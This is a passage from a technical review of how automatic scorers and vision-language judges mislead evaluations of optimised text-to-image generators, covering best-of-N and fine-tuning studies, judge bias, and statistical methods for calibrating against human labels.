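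They also replaced the shared target, which they blame for shortcuts, with separate targets for each prompt. They generated a set of images for each prompt and used as targets those that no other image in the set matched or beat on every score. An image of an empty room therefore did not have to score as high as a dramatic portrait. Once only reliable scorers remain, better images found during training can become new targets.

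People judged the results, and Ba and colleagues report a win rate of nearly 80%. But only 17% of the images beat the baseline on all four scores.

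## Why a judge can be accurate on random images and wrong on selected ones

Developers often use one scorer to choose images or train a generator, and a second scorer, the judge, to report how good the results are. For a judge that marks each image as correct or incorrect, two error rates matter: the share $t$ of correct images that it passes, and the share $w$ of wrong images that it passes. As in the earlier calculation for GenEval, if a share $h$ of a method's images is truly correct, the judge passes a share $s = h\,t + (1 - h)\,w$. If the judge has the same $t$ and $w$ for both methods in a comparison, the reported gap is

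$$s_1 - s_2 = (t - w)(h_1 - h_2).$$

If both methods have $t = 0.95$ and $w = 0.2$, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to a measured gap of 7.5, but the better method still scores higher. If either rate differs between the methods, the measured gap can grow, vanish or reverse. A test on random images from one generator gives only one pair of rates, so it can't show whether they also hold for images that a picker chose or a fine-tuned generator made.

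### A fine-tuned generator against the best of 16

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured both rates while comparing two ways to get images that match their prompts. The first draws one image from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward. The second, best-of-16, draws 16 images from the original model and keeps the one that InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model, scores highest. As in VQAScore, the score is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt.

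The 398 test prompts are written in GenEval's style, for example "a photo of five teddy bears". Bhatnagar used two automatic judges. The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. The detector judge finds objects with OWLv2, which can search for any named object, then applies GenEval's rules and CLIP colour classifier.

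Bhatnagar's registered plan counted an image as correct only if both judges passed it, and by that rule best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind the fine-tuned generator. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points ahead when scored by the vision-language judge alone. Because of this disagreement, Bhatnagar had people label one image picked by best-of-16 and one from the fine-tuned generator for every prompt, without telling them which method had produced each image.

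People judged 70.4% of the images picked by best-of-16 correct and 75.9% of the fine-tuned ones, a gap of 5.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3). The table compares this with the judges' verdicts on the same 796 images. The image counts were calculated from the published percentages, and a negative difference means that best-of-16 had a lower share of correct images.

| Judge | Correct picks passed (of 280) | Wrong picks passed (of 118) | Correct fine-tuned images passed (of 302) | Wrong fine-tuned images passed (of 96) | Difference (points) |
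|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 280 | 0 | 302 | 0 | -5.5 |
| Vision-language judge | 266 (95.0%) | 41 (34.7%) | 287 (95.0%) | 18 (18.8%) | +0.5 |
| Detector judge | 221 (78.9%) | 16 (13.6%) | 271 (89.7%) | 9 (9.4%) | -10.8 |
| Both must pass | 218 (77.9%) | 13 (11.0%) | 264 (87.4%) | 7 (7.3%) | -10.1 |

The vision-language judge passes 307 of the 398 best-of-16 picks (77.1%), of which 266 are correct and 41 are wrong. It passes 305 of the fine-tuned images (76.6%), of which 287 are correct and 18 are wrong. It passes correct images at the same rate for both methods, so the distortion comes from how often it passes wrong ones. If it had passed wrong picks at the 18.8% rate it did for wrong fine-tuned images, it would have put best-of-16 about 4.2 points behind. The extra false passes hide that whole gap.

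The detector judge passes 237 picks (59.5%) and 280 fine-tuned images (70.4%). The gap arises mainly because the judge rejects a larger share of the correct picks than of the correct fine-tuned images. If it had passed 89.7% of the correct picks, as it did with the correct fine-tuned images, the gap would have been only 3.2 points.

Bhatnagar repeated the check on a new random draw of images, and the two judges' errors were again in opposite directions. Best-of-16 was behind by 6.5 points when people judged the images, behind by 10.3 with the detector judge, and ahead by 3.5 with the vision-language judge.

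### Mistakes that survive the picker

According to Bhatnagar, the false passes occur because a picker discards images with mistakes it can detect. The wrong images that remain tend to contain mistakes that a vision-language model misses, so a judge that works in a similar way will often miss them too.

Suppose all 16 images for a prompt are wrong. Thirteen have obvious mistakes, which the judge passes 5% of the time, and three have subtle ones, which it passes 60% of the time. The judge would pass about 15% of these images if we drew them at random. But if the picker always keeps one of the subtle failures, the judge passes 60% of the picks, even though its ability to judge any particular image hasn't changed.

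*Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) finds that the gain from selecting images depends on the selecting model's likelihood ratio, here $t/w$. For a judge, the same ratio measures how strongly a pass suggests that the image is correct. Bhatnagar's vision-language judge has a ratio of about 5.1 on fine-tuned images but only 2.7 on picked ones.

Raising the probability the judge required to pass an image from 0.5 to 0.82 barely helped. In the repeat check, the share of wrong picks it passed fell from 40.9% to 40.0%, and the share of wrong fine-tuned images it passed fell from 6.7% to 5.6%.

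Neither a judge from a different model family nor a larger judge removed the leniency. The picker and the original judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, so Bhatnagar tested Idefics3-8B, whose language model is Llama 3.1. On the images in the table, it passed 32.2% of the wrong picks and 17.7% of the wrong fine-tuned images. Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times as large as the original judge, passed 33.1% and 14.6%.

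There is weaker evidence that similarity between picker and judge makes the problem worse. When Bhatnagar tried two pickers from other families, the vision-language judge put their picks 1.2 and 2.5 points behind the fine-tuned images, while the original picker's were 2.0 points ahead. But the two pickers' results under the registered rule fell by similar amounts, so they may have been worse pickers.

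Selection may not be the only reason the judge passes so many wrong picks. The original generator is particularly bad at prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. About 40 of the 118 wrong picks come from the 79 position prompts, compared with about 11 of the 96 wrong fine-tuned images. If vision-language models judge positions poorly in general, they would pass more of the original generator's wrong images even without selection.

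The results by prompt type support this concern. On position prompts, people found 29 fewer correct images among the picks than among the fine-tuned images, while the judge passed only five fewer. This 24-image gap is as large as the judge's error over all 398 prompts. In the repeat check, position prompts account for a little over half of the error. A cleaner test of selection would compare the wrong picks with random wrong images for the same prompts.

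### When the judge does the picking

Bhatnagar also ran a check without the separate picker. This check put the original generator's images for each prompt in random order and took the first of eight that both automatic judges passed, or the first image if none passed. In an earlier hand check, all 50 sampled images that both judges had passed were correct. But people marked 8.4% of the passing images chosen by this search as wrong, and about one in five of those for position prompts.

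One reason is that repeated attempts give difficult prompts more chances to produce a false pass. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao et al., 2026) distinguishes this effect from the choice of a particular image within a prompt. Suppose that 90% of single images pass on an easy prompt and 5% of those are wrong, while 10% pass on a hard prompt and 50% of those are wrong. With one attempt at each prompt, 9.5% of the passing images are wrong on average. With up to 16 attempts, the easy prompt almost always yields a passing image and the hard one yields one 81% of the time. The share of wrong images then rises to 25%, although the judge's reliability on each prompt has not changed.

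This matters when a threshold set on single images is then used in a search. Yin and colleagues set a threshold this way for a search over up to 16 FLUX.1-dev images per prompt. The images that the search released had an average risk of 0.310, where 0 means that they meet every requirement in the prompt. When they instead set the threshold by running the whole search on separate prompts, the risk was 0.162, though the stricter threshold may leave more prompts without an image.

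Another vision-language model estimated the risk, and by default it came from the same Qwen family as the model that selected the images. If the two models share errors, the true risk could be higher than either figure. The experiment still shows that a threshold that works for single images may not work for the output of a search.

### Why the detector judge favours fine-tuned images

Fine-tuning can make correct images easier for the judge to classify, which is a different problem from making wrong images pass. Suppose a generator draws pizzas in two shades of pink. People would accept both shades, but the judge's colour classifier labels only one as pink. Training on the classifier's output will make that shade more common. The judge then rejects fewer of the generator's correct images, even if people see no improvement.

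Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct images with easily classified colours and 30% of those with difficult ones. If the original generator makes equal numbers of each, the judge passes 62.5% of its correct images. If training raises the share with easily classified colours to 80%, the judge passes 82%.

Bhatnagar's figures for prompts with colours are similar. The detector judge passed 60.7% of the correct picks and 81.8% of the correct fine-tuned images. On prompts without colours, the rates differed by only 4.8 points. The judge records which check an image fails, and failed colour checks accounted for 71% of the overall difference between the two rates.

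The detector judge shares its CLIP colour classifier with the GenEval reward, but not its object detector. When Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with SigLIP, a similar model trained elsewhere, the difference on colour prompts fell only from 22.8 to 20.6 points. In the repeat check it fell from 23.1 to 12.6. So the shared classifier explains at most part of the bias. Fine-tuning may have taught the generator to produce colours that classifiers of this kind recognise easily, but Bhatnagar did not test that directly.

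Object size cannot explain the preference for the fine-tuned generator's images. Larger objects would be easier to detect, but the objects in these images were smaller, filling 17% of the picture on average, compared with 30% in the original generator's images.

The training reward was even more uneven. On the 258 prompts whose objects GenEval's detector can recognise, it passed 61.8% of the correct best-of-16 picks and 85.6% of the correct fine-tuned images. The reward gave the fine-tuned model a 16.7-point lead over best-of-16, compared with 5.8 points in people's judgements. A developer who evaluates a generator with the reward it was trained on could therefore greatly overstate its lead.

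Fine-tuning did improve the generator, however. On position prompts, people rated it about 37 points ahead of best-of-16. On the other prompts, they rated best-of-16 ahead by 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The fine-tuned generator was ahead overall, but the detector judge's scores overstated its lead and the vision-language judge's scores did not show it.

### Why a check on photographs was not enough

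Some prompts name objects outside COCO, which the GenEval reward cannot recognise. To decide which objects to use, Bhatnagar tested both judges on photographs from LVIS, which labels a wide range of everyday objects. An object qualified if each judge found it in at least 80% of the photographs containing it. Of 70 candidates, 12 had too few photographs, 6 failed the test and 52 remained.

Testing the judges on photographs was a sensible way to remove objects they could not recognise at all, but it measured only how often they found an object that was present. It did not measure how often they would pass a wrong image, or whether they could check the object's colour in a generated picture. It also could not show that their error rates would be the same for the original and fine-tuned generators, because neither had made the photographs.

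On the 21 prompts that gave two of these new objects different colours, people in the repeat check found 95.2% of the images correct for both methods. On the same images, the registered rule put best-of-16 behind by 23.8 points. With so few prompts the exact figure is uncertain, but the photo check clearly did not guarantee a fair comparison.

### Limits of the human checks

The human checks were not part of Bhatnagar's registered plan. Bhatnagar added the first after seeing that the automatic judges disagreed, so it is exploratory. The repeat check had its own plan, fixed before anyone drew its images, so it is stronger evidence that people see a real gap. Both checks used the same prompts and stored image sets, so they are not fully independent.

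Three people provided the labels, and two of them made nearly all the labels in these checks. Most images received only one label. In the first check, the two main labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both labelled, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the result. But they could share an interpretation of the prompts that other people would reject.

The evidence of error is stronger for the vision-language judge than for the detector judge. Averaged over both checks, the vision-language judge understated the gap by 8.0 points (95% interval 4.6 to 11.6), while the detector judge overstated it by 4.5 points (0.6 to 8.4). In the repeat check alone, the detector judge's effect on the gap could have been due to chance. Its tendency to miss correct picks more often than correct fine-tuned images was clearer, and remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

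The human results also cover only one main generator and one fine-tuned version of it. With FLUX.1-dev, the automatic judges disagreed in much the same way. Best-of-16 was 9.2 points behind with the detector judge and 0.3 points ahead with the vision-language judge. Nobody has labelled those images, so we can't tell from them which judge is closer to human judgement. All the prompts follow the templates used in fine-tuning, which may favour the fine-tuned generator. The labels concern correctness rather than beauty or realism.

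### Judges that favour their own output

A judge may also favour particular models even when their output has not been filtered. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each write captions for 4,500 photographs and then score the captions from all 12.

A model may give its own caption a high score simply because the caption is good. Two standardisation steps separated quality from preference. The first was applied to each judge's scores and removed differences in strictness. The second was applied to the scores that each caption writer received from the different judges. After both steps, a positive value means that a model rates its own captions more favourably than the other judges do on average.

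All 12 models had positive values. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which mentioned beehives and a beekeeper that were not in the photograph. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another, with positive values in nine of 12 combinations.

This is a good reason to be careful with related models, but it is not direct evidence about generated images. A caption writer produces the text that it later judges, while a picker only chooses an image that another model made. Bhatnagar's result with Idefics3 also suggests that a judge can pass a picker's mistakes even when the two models are from different families.

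The direction of self-preference bias varies between judges, so it has to be measured for each model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 language models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine favoured it less than they should have, and three showed no clear bias.

### Unequal errors between generators

A judge's error rate can differ between generators even when the images are unselected. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, using prompts that ask for a specific number of things, such as chairs, dresser drawers or clover leaflets. They tested 20 judges, combining five vision-language models with four ways of asking for a count. Some judges could reject an unclear image, and some received examples.

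On 2,280 images, human labels put Qwen-Image-2512 ahead of FLUX.2-dev by 25.4 points. All 20 judges underestimated this gap, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. The judge that agreed best with the human labels still put it at only 16.3 points. One judge was only 2.9 points too low across all the images, but it put the two generators less than half a point apart.

A smaller gap alone does not prove that the error rates differ. By the formula above, equal rates with $t - w = 0.64$ would also reduce a gap of 25.4 points to 16.3. A reversed order is stronger evidence, because equal rates can reverse the order only if the judge passes wrong images more often than correct ones.

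Li and colleagues found such a reversal when they added the generator Z-Image. According to the human labels, 71.3% of its images were correct, compared with 66.6% for FLUX.2-dev. They tested four versions of one judge, and all four scored FLUX.2-dev higher, by 3.1 to 6.4 points. These versions scored Z-Image fairly accurately but overrated FLUX.2-dev.

Traffic lights caused much of the problem. FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole, which the labelling rules did not allow, and only 15.6% of its traffic-light images were suitable for counting. Many judges still found the requested number of lights and passed the image. Three judges overrated these images by more than 74 points.

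Another labeller might reasonably accept such traffic lights, and excluding them changes the order of Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev under both human and automatic scoring. The labellers were also authors of the study. The reversal is therefore a clear example of how a judge can distort a comparison, but weak evidence about which generator is better at counting in general.

The problem persisted with more capable judges. On a sample of traffic-light and clover images, GPT-5.5 overrated the traffic lights by 10.6 points. It also gave the correct number of leaflets for only 60% of the clover images in which people could count them. Claude Opus 4.7 did not overrate the traffic lights but was no better at counting leaflets.

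### Combining several judges

In Bhatnagar's first human check, requiring both the lenient vision-language judge and the strict detector judge to pass an image reduced the number of wrong picks that passed from 41 under the vision-language judge alone to 13. But it also rejected every correct image that the detector judge had missed. Those misses were more common among the picks, so the combined rule put best-of-16 behind by 10.1 points, almost as far as the detector judge alone did.

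Accepting an image if either judge passes it has the opposite weakness, because this rule keeps all the vision-language judge's false passes. It would pass 313 picks and 314 fine-tuned images, calculated from the totals for each judge and for both together, so the gap would almost disappear.

Averaging the two reported gaps does not reliably match the gap that people saw. The average was close in the first check (5.2 points, compared with a human figure of 5.5) but not in the repeat check (3.4 compared with 6.5). Two errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are the same size, and nobody can tell whether they are without human labels.

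Koyama and colleagues had more success with a weighted combination of five models, including GPT-4o. The combination's preference for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, and it agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. Such a combination can work when each member favours different models, because no single preference dominates. Bhatnagar's three vision-language judges were all too lenient towards the same selected images, so averaging their verdicts would leave most of that error.

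## How to measure the gap between score and human judgement

The only direct way to measure the gap between score and human judgement is to have people judge the optimised images. Bhatnagar's automatic judges erred in opposite directions, and only human labels showed by how much. Several cheaper checks can warn of a gap or help explain it, but each misses some kinds of error.

### Correlation on a benchmark

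A rank correlation on a benchmark measures how well a scorer orders images like those in the benchmark. A low correlation is a good reason to reject a scorer, but a high one doesn't show that the scores are at the right level or that the order still holds among optimised images. In Ding and colleagues' test, the measure with the highest correlation on damaged photographs matched people's judgements of optimised images at close to the chance rate.

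Researchers often compare a scorer's correlation with the agreement between two groups of people. Bylinskii, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2021), in *Memorability*, report that when the participants of a memory experiment are split into two random halves, the two rankings correlate at 0.68 to 0.83, depending on the image set. This figure is too low to be a scorer's upper limit, because both halves contain noise and a perfect scorer would have none. If the halves correlate at 0.68, a perfect scorer would reach about $\sqrt{0.68} = 0.82$ against one half, and about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.68/1.68} = 0.90$ against both halves combined. MemNet's correlation of 0.64 therefore leaves more room for improvement than the usual comparison with 0.68 suggests.

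### Separate calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the average human rating of the images in each score band. Photographs, generated images and optimised images each need their own curve. Raters should see all three kinds in mixed order and rate them on one scale, or an offset between the kinds could go unnoticed. The averages below are invented, for a scorer that predicts ratings from 1 to 10.

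| Score | Photographs | Generated images | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 | none |
| 6 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 7 to 8 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 8 to 9 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

This scorer is accurate on photographs but scores ordinary generated images about a point too high, an error that subtracting a point would nearly fix. Among the optimised images, people rate those scoring 8.5 barely higher than those scoring 6.5. A single calibration curve for all images could hide this. If nine in ten of the images scoring 8 to 9 were photographs, the average human rating in that band would be 8.1, and the scorer would look well calibrated.

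With 50 images per cell and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the ratings, each average has a margin of error of about 0.4, and the table would take 550 images. It would show how far to discount a score, but only for the optimiser and strength that produced the images, because a longer search may reach a score of 8 in a different way. For a preference model, the three curves would show the size of the majority against the difference in score.

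### Why random audits miss the problem

Suppose a developer has people judge 1,000 random images from a generator as good or bad. About 10 of them will be in the top 1% of scores. If the share judged good is near one half, its 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ images, or 31 percentage points for 10 images. The audit would measure the quality of typical images precisely but give almost no information about the ones an optimiser selects. In the earlier pool with two kinds of image, quality fell among images scoring above 3, and such an audit would include only six or seven images in that range.

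One can try to rescue the audit by giving more weight to the images that best-of-N would be likely to choose. The weight is the factor from the earlier divergence calculation, $w = Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the share of images for the same prompt that score lower. Among random images, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The estimate of quality after selection is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

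For $N = 16$, the top-scoring tenth of the images carries 81% of the total weight, so most of the labels hardly count. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes it as a popular heuristic. It is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n\,\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

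The two averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,du = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = \int_0^1 N^2 u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1},$$

and therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,(2N-1)}{N^2}.$$

| N | What 1,000 random labels are worth | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 438 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 121 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 2 | no useful estimate |

For best-of-16, labelling 1,000 of the images it picks would take the same human work and bring the margin back to 3.1 points.

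Reweighting can fail completely when the generator has been fine-tuned. For example, if the new generator draws a third arm in 30% of its images and the original did so once in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 images from the original will almost certainly contain no third arm. The reweighted average then describes only the other 70% of the new images. The effective sample size does not reveal this, because it depends only on the images in the sample. If a three-armed image did appear, its weight of 30,000 would dominate the average. If the original could never produce such an image, no weighting could correct for its absence (the problem of missing support).

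### Comparing optimised images with their starting points

The same 1,000 judgements are far more useful if people judge optimised images. A sound design uses five strengths of optimisation, with 200 prompts at each. The strengths might be 2, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates for best-of-N, or five saved versions of the generator for fine-tuning. For every prompt, one person sees the optimised image beside its starting image and chooses the better one. The starting image for a fine-tuned generator is what the original generator makes from the same prompt and random noise, while for best-of-N it can be one more random image.

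Raters should not know which image was optimised, and both the side each image appears on and the order of optimisation strengths should be random. A few pairs of unoptimised images are a useful control, because each side should win about half of them. With 200 answers at each strength, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

The human test has to measure what the scorer predicts. For memorability this means a memory test, as in *GANalyze*, because people are poor judges of which images they will remember, according to Bylinskii and colleagues.

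The next table shows an invented result.

| Strength | Rise in average score (standard deviations) | Share preferring the optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 43% |

Between strengths 3 and 5, the score keeps rising while preference drops by 24 points. The margin of error for a difference between two strengths is about 10 points, so this drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. At strength 4, people still prefer the optimised image to the starting one, but probably by less than at strength 3. A developer who checked only whether people preferred optimised images to the starting ones would go on to strength 4 and lose part of the gain.

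The exact turning point is uncertain because 64%, 67% and 58% lie within 10 points of each other. Showing people the images from strengths 3 and 4 side by side would locate it better. This kind of comparison between strengths also helps when people almost always prefer the optimised image. If they chose it 97% of the time at two successive strengths, the images might still be improving, because that percentage has almost no room to rise.

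Choosing the strength with the highest preference brings back the optimizer's curse. If all five strengths were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured share would overstate the true share by about 4 points on average. Measuring the chosen strength again on a fresh set of prompts removes this bias from the final figure.

A small audit can easily miss a real difference. The human comparison in Bhatnagar's registered plan covered only 80 prompts. In that comparison, best-of-16 came out 1.3 points behind the fine-tuned generator, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. The gap became clear only in the two later checks, which covered all 398 prompts.

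The prompts should also be new to the generator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers tune their models to public prompt sets, deliberately or not. Their paper, *DynT2I-Eval*, splits 14,845 long image descriptions into parts such as subject, setting and lighting, and recombines these into new prompts, with around a trillion possible combinations. It uses automatic judges, so the new prompts alone do not reveal a scorer's errors, but they could be used in a human audit.

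### Pairs that differ in one fault

The audit measures how much people dislike the optimised images, but it doesn't explain why the scorer overrates them. To investigate that, researchers can test the scorer on pairs of images in which only one has a particular fault. People need to label these pairs only once, and researchers can then test every new scorer on them. Most scorers did little better than guessing on Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of this kind.

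If a test compares two different pictures made from the same prompt, a scorer may prefer the faulty one for its colours. A stricter test would compare an image with a copy that differs only in one fault, such as a sixth finger. The size of the difference in score matters too. If the extra finger lowers the score by 0.02, while scores for images from the same prompt typically differ by 0.2, optimising for the score will do little to prevent extra fingers.

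This test can show that a scorer fails to detect a given fault, or even raises the score for it, but not how often an optimiser will produce that fault. The pairs also can't include faults nobody has thought of yet.

### Held-out scorers

A held-out scorer is one that the optimiser did not use. If its scores fall while the optimised score rises, something has probably gone wrong. This check works well for errors peculiar to one scorer, which are common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, report that optimising a language model's answers for one reward model may not raise their score on another, even if both were trained on the same data.

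A fall in the second scorer's score does not always indicate a problem, because the two scorers may measure different things. On the *DynT2I-Eval* leaderboards, for example, the generator Z-Image-Turbo ranked first of 12 for perceptual quality and last for aesthetic quality.

A rise in both scores also doesn't prove that people will like the images, since the two scorers may share an error. Yin and colleagues checked their held-out judge with a human audit of the images that their search released. Setting the threshold on the whole search roughly halved the risk as measured by the judge, and the share of released images in which people found at least one failure fell from 38% to 28%. These are different measures, so we can't compare them exactly, but the audit confirmed the direction of the change. The new threshold also reduced the share of prompts that received an image, from 57% to 44%.

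A held-out scorer becomes less useful as developers use it to choose between versions of a generator. Repeatedly picking the version with the best held-out score also optimises that score, though more slowly than direct optimisation would.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of scorers that predict the same judgement. Write the score from member $k$ as

$$s_k = h + c + e_k,$$

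where $h$ is the human judgement, $c$ is an error that all members share and $e_k$ is the member's own error. Averaging many members shrinks the influence of the $e_k$, but leaves $c$ untouched. The difference between two members is $e_k - e_j$, which does not contain $c$ at all. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point in more general terms. Disagreement reveals the members' individual errors, but an optimiser can still exploit the shared one without causing any.

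If five scorers all overrate saturated colours, they may agree almost perfectly on a garish picture. This is a serious risk because so many image scorers build on CLIP. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of language reward models work better when their members differ in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. Even those ensembles did not stop reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

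*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with school maths problems, where the right answers are known. A language model trained on the combined reward from several evaluators solved more problems at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Strong disagreement between scorers is a good reason to ask people about an image, although one of the scorers may well be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence about whether the scores match human judgement, especially when the scorers are related.

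### Detectors of unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar images estimates directly how far an image lies from a scorer's training data. A simple version uses a network to extract the image's features and measures their distance from those of the nearest training images. The developer might set a distance threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images. If the same threshold flags 40% of the images at strength 4, the old human labels probably no longer cover the kind of images the optimiser is producing.

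The detector is limited by its features, which may not capture a flaw such as a dog's fifth leg. An alarm also doesn't mean the score is wrong, because some scorers generalise well to new kinds of image, and a familiar image can still get the wrong score.

A related check is to train a classifier to distinguish the labelled images from the current ones. If the two training sets are equally large and $p$ is the classifier's probability that an image is a current one, $p/(1-p)$ estimates the image's weight for reweighting. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, they don't overlap, so reweighting can't work and people have to label new images.

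All these warnings work best for choosing which images people look at. If the developer adds a detector's output to the reward, the optimiser will start to exploit the detector's errors too.

### Recalibrating the score

Once people have rated some optimised images, researchers can use those ratings to convert scores into expected ratings. In the invented calibration table, a score of 8 to 9 for an optimised image converts to a rating of 5.6. The converted figures reflect human judgement more accurately, but they won't always improve the selection. Best-of-N picks the same image as before unless the curve turns downwards, so that a higher score converts to a lower rating.

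The conversion from score to human rating stops being accurate once optimisation resumes. Suppose images that score 8 have an average human rating of 6.8 halfway through fine-tuning. By the end, the generator may reach the same score with stronger colours and worse hands, and the average rating at that score may be 5. Using the recalibrated score as the new target doesn't avoid this, because the optimiser then moves towards images on which the recalibrated score is too high.

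When an algorithm uses a fitted model to propose new inputs, those inputs depend on the model's training data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Each time the developer refits the scorer, the optimiser proposes different images, so each round needs new labels.

Yin and colleagues applied the same principle when they set a threshold on the output of their whole search, which lowered the risk from 0.310 to 0.162. Much of that improvement has a simpler cause. Their original threshold treated several images of one prompt as independent, and setting it with one image per prompt lowered the risk to 0.196, about three quarters of the full reduction.

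To allow for chance, they add a safety margin to the average risk $\hat{R}$ of the $n$ released images, and require that

$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

stays below the permitted risk, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. With 175 released images and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 8 points. For a guarantee that holds while choosing among 201 thresholds, one divides $\delta$ by 201, and the margin grows to 15 points. Human labels could replace the automatic judge in this procedure. The guarantee would still apply only while the prompts and the search stay the same.

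### Combining a few labels with many scores

If people can label only a few hundred images, the scores of thousands of others can still make the estimate somewhat more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for this that makes no assumptions about the scorer. In the form given by *PERRY* (2025), the estimate of an average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big),$$

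where $f$ is the scorer's prediction, $M$ is the number of unlabelled images, and $y_i$ is the human judgement of the $i$th of $n$ labelled ones. The first term is the scorer's average, and the second corrects it by the average error on the labelled images.

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 images from a fine-tuned generator, and people label another 200 chosen at random. The judge passes 160 of the 200 and people pass 130, so the judge's pass rate is 15 points too high. Subtracting that from 82% gives an estimate of 67%. If the judge and the people disagree on 38 of the 200 images, the margin of error is about 5.7 points. The labels alone would have given 65% with a margin of 6.6 points. The method saves some labelling, but not much unless the judge is very accurate.

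Adding a poor judge's predictions can make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a factor $\lambda$ chosen from the data. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the labels.

The labelled images must be a random sample of the images being evaluated. If the 200 labelled images came from the original generator instead, and the judge was right about them on average, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 82%. A comparison of two methods needs a separate correction for each, because a judge can make different errors on each method's images, as Bhatnagar's judges did.

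### Ranges for single images

Conformal prediction gives a range for the human rating of a single image, whereas prediction-powered inference estimates an average. In a simple version of conformal prediction, people rate a set of images, and the evaluator finds a distance such that about 90% of the ratings are within that distance of the image's score. The range for a new image is its score plus or minus that distance. This range will contain the human rating about 90% of the time, even if the scorer is poor, as long as the new image comes from the same source as the rated ones.

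Optimised images break that condition. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each error by the likelihood ratio, which is the image's probability in use divided by its probability among the rated images. For best-of-N, this ratio is the earlier $Nu^{N-1}$. Suppose the ratings are within 1 point of the score for the lowest-scoring 90% of images, and the errors in the top 10% are spread evenly between 0 and 3 points. The unweighted range is at most 1 point either side. Weighting for best-of-16 widens it to about 2.6 points either side, because most of the weight lies in the top 10%.

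*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee is exact only if the weights are known, and that every image in use must have had some chance of appearing among the rated ones. A fine-tuned generator can easily violate both assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this form of the method for covariate shift, in which only the images change, so a change in people's standards would also break the guarantee.

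Even with the right weights, the guarantee holds only on average over images. A 90% range might contain the rating for 95% of portraits and only 60% of crowd scenes. Large weights also make the result less reliable for any one set of labels. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group of inputs has a likelihood ratio of about 21, and any bound scaled by the largest ratio treats the labelled set as if it were 21 times smaller. The largest ratio for best-of-16 is 16, so such a bound would treat the labelled set as if it were 16 times smaller.

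When an optimiser uses the scorer to propose new inputs, the range also has to account for the optimiser. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) explains that in protein design, the same protein can get a different range depending on the algorithm that proposed it, and the ranges grow as the designs move away from the training data. For images far from the rated ones, the range may cover the whole rating scale, which would be correct but wouldn't help anyone choose a picture.

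### Disagreement and missed faults

Human judgements also contain errors. A 65% preference can mean that most people mildly prefer one image, or that two thirds of people strongly prefer it and the rest dislike it. Distinguishing these cases requires several judgements of each pair. To estimate only the average preference, it is better to spread the judgements over more prompts. If two people's answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, five answers on each of 200 pairs provide only about as much information about the average as 333 independent answers.

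Some disagreement between human judges comes from ambiguity in the question they are asked. Bhatnagar had a second person check which prompts only one of two generators could solve, and the two labellers agreed on 50 of 55 prompts. They disagreed on the other five because they interpreted a colour or a count differently. Written rules for such cases changed the number of prompts that only one generator could solve from 20 for one and 3 for the other to 20 and 5.

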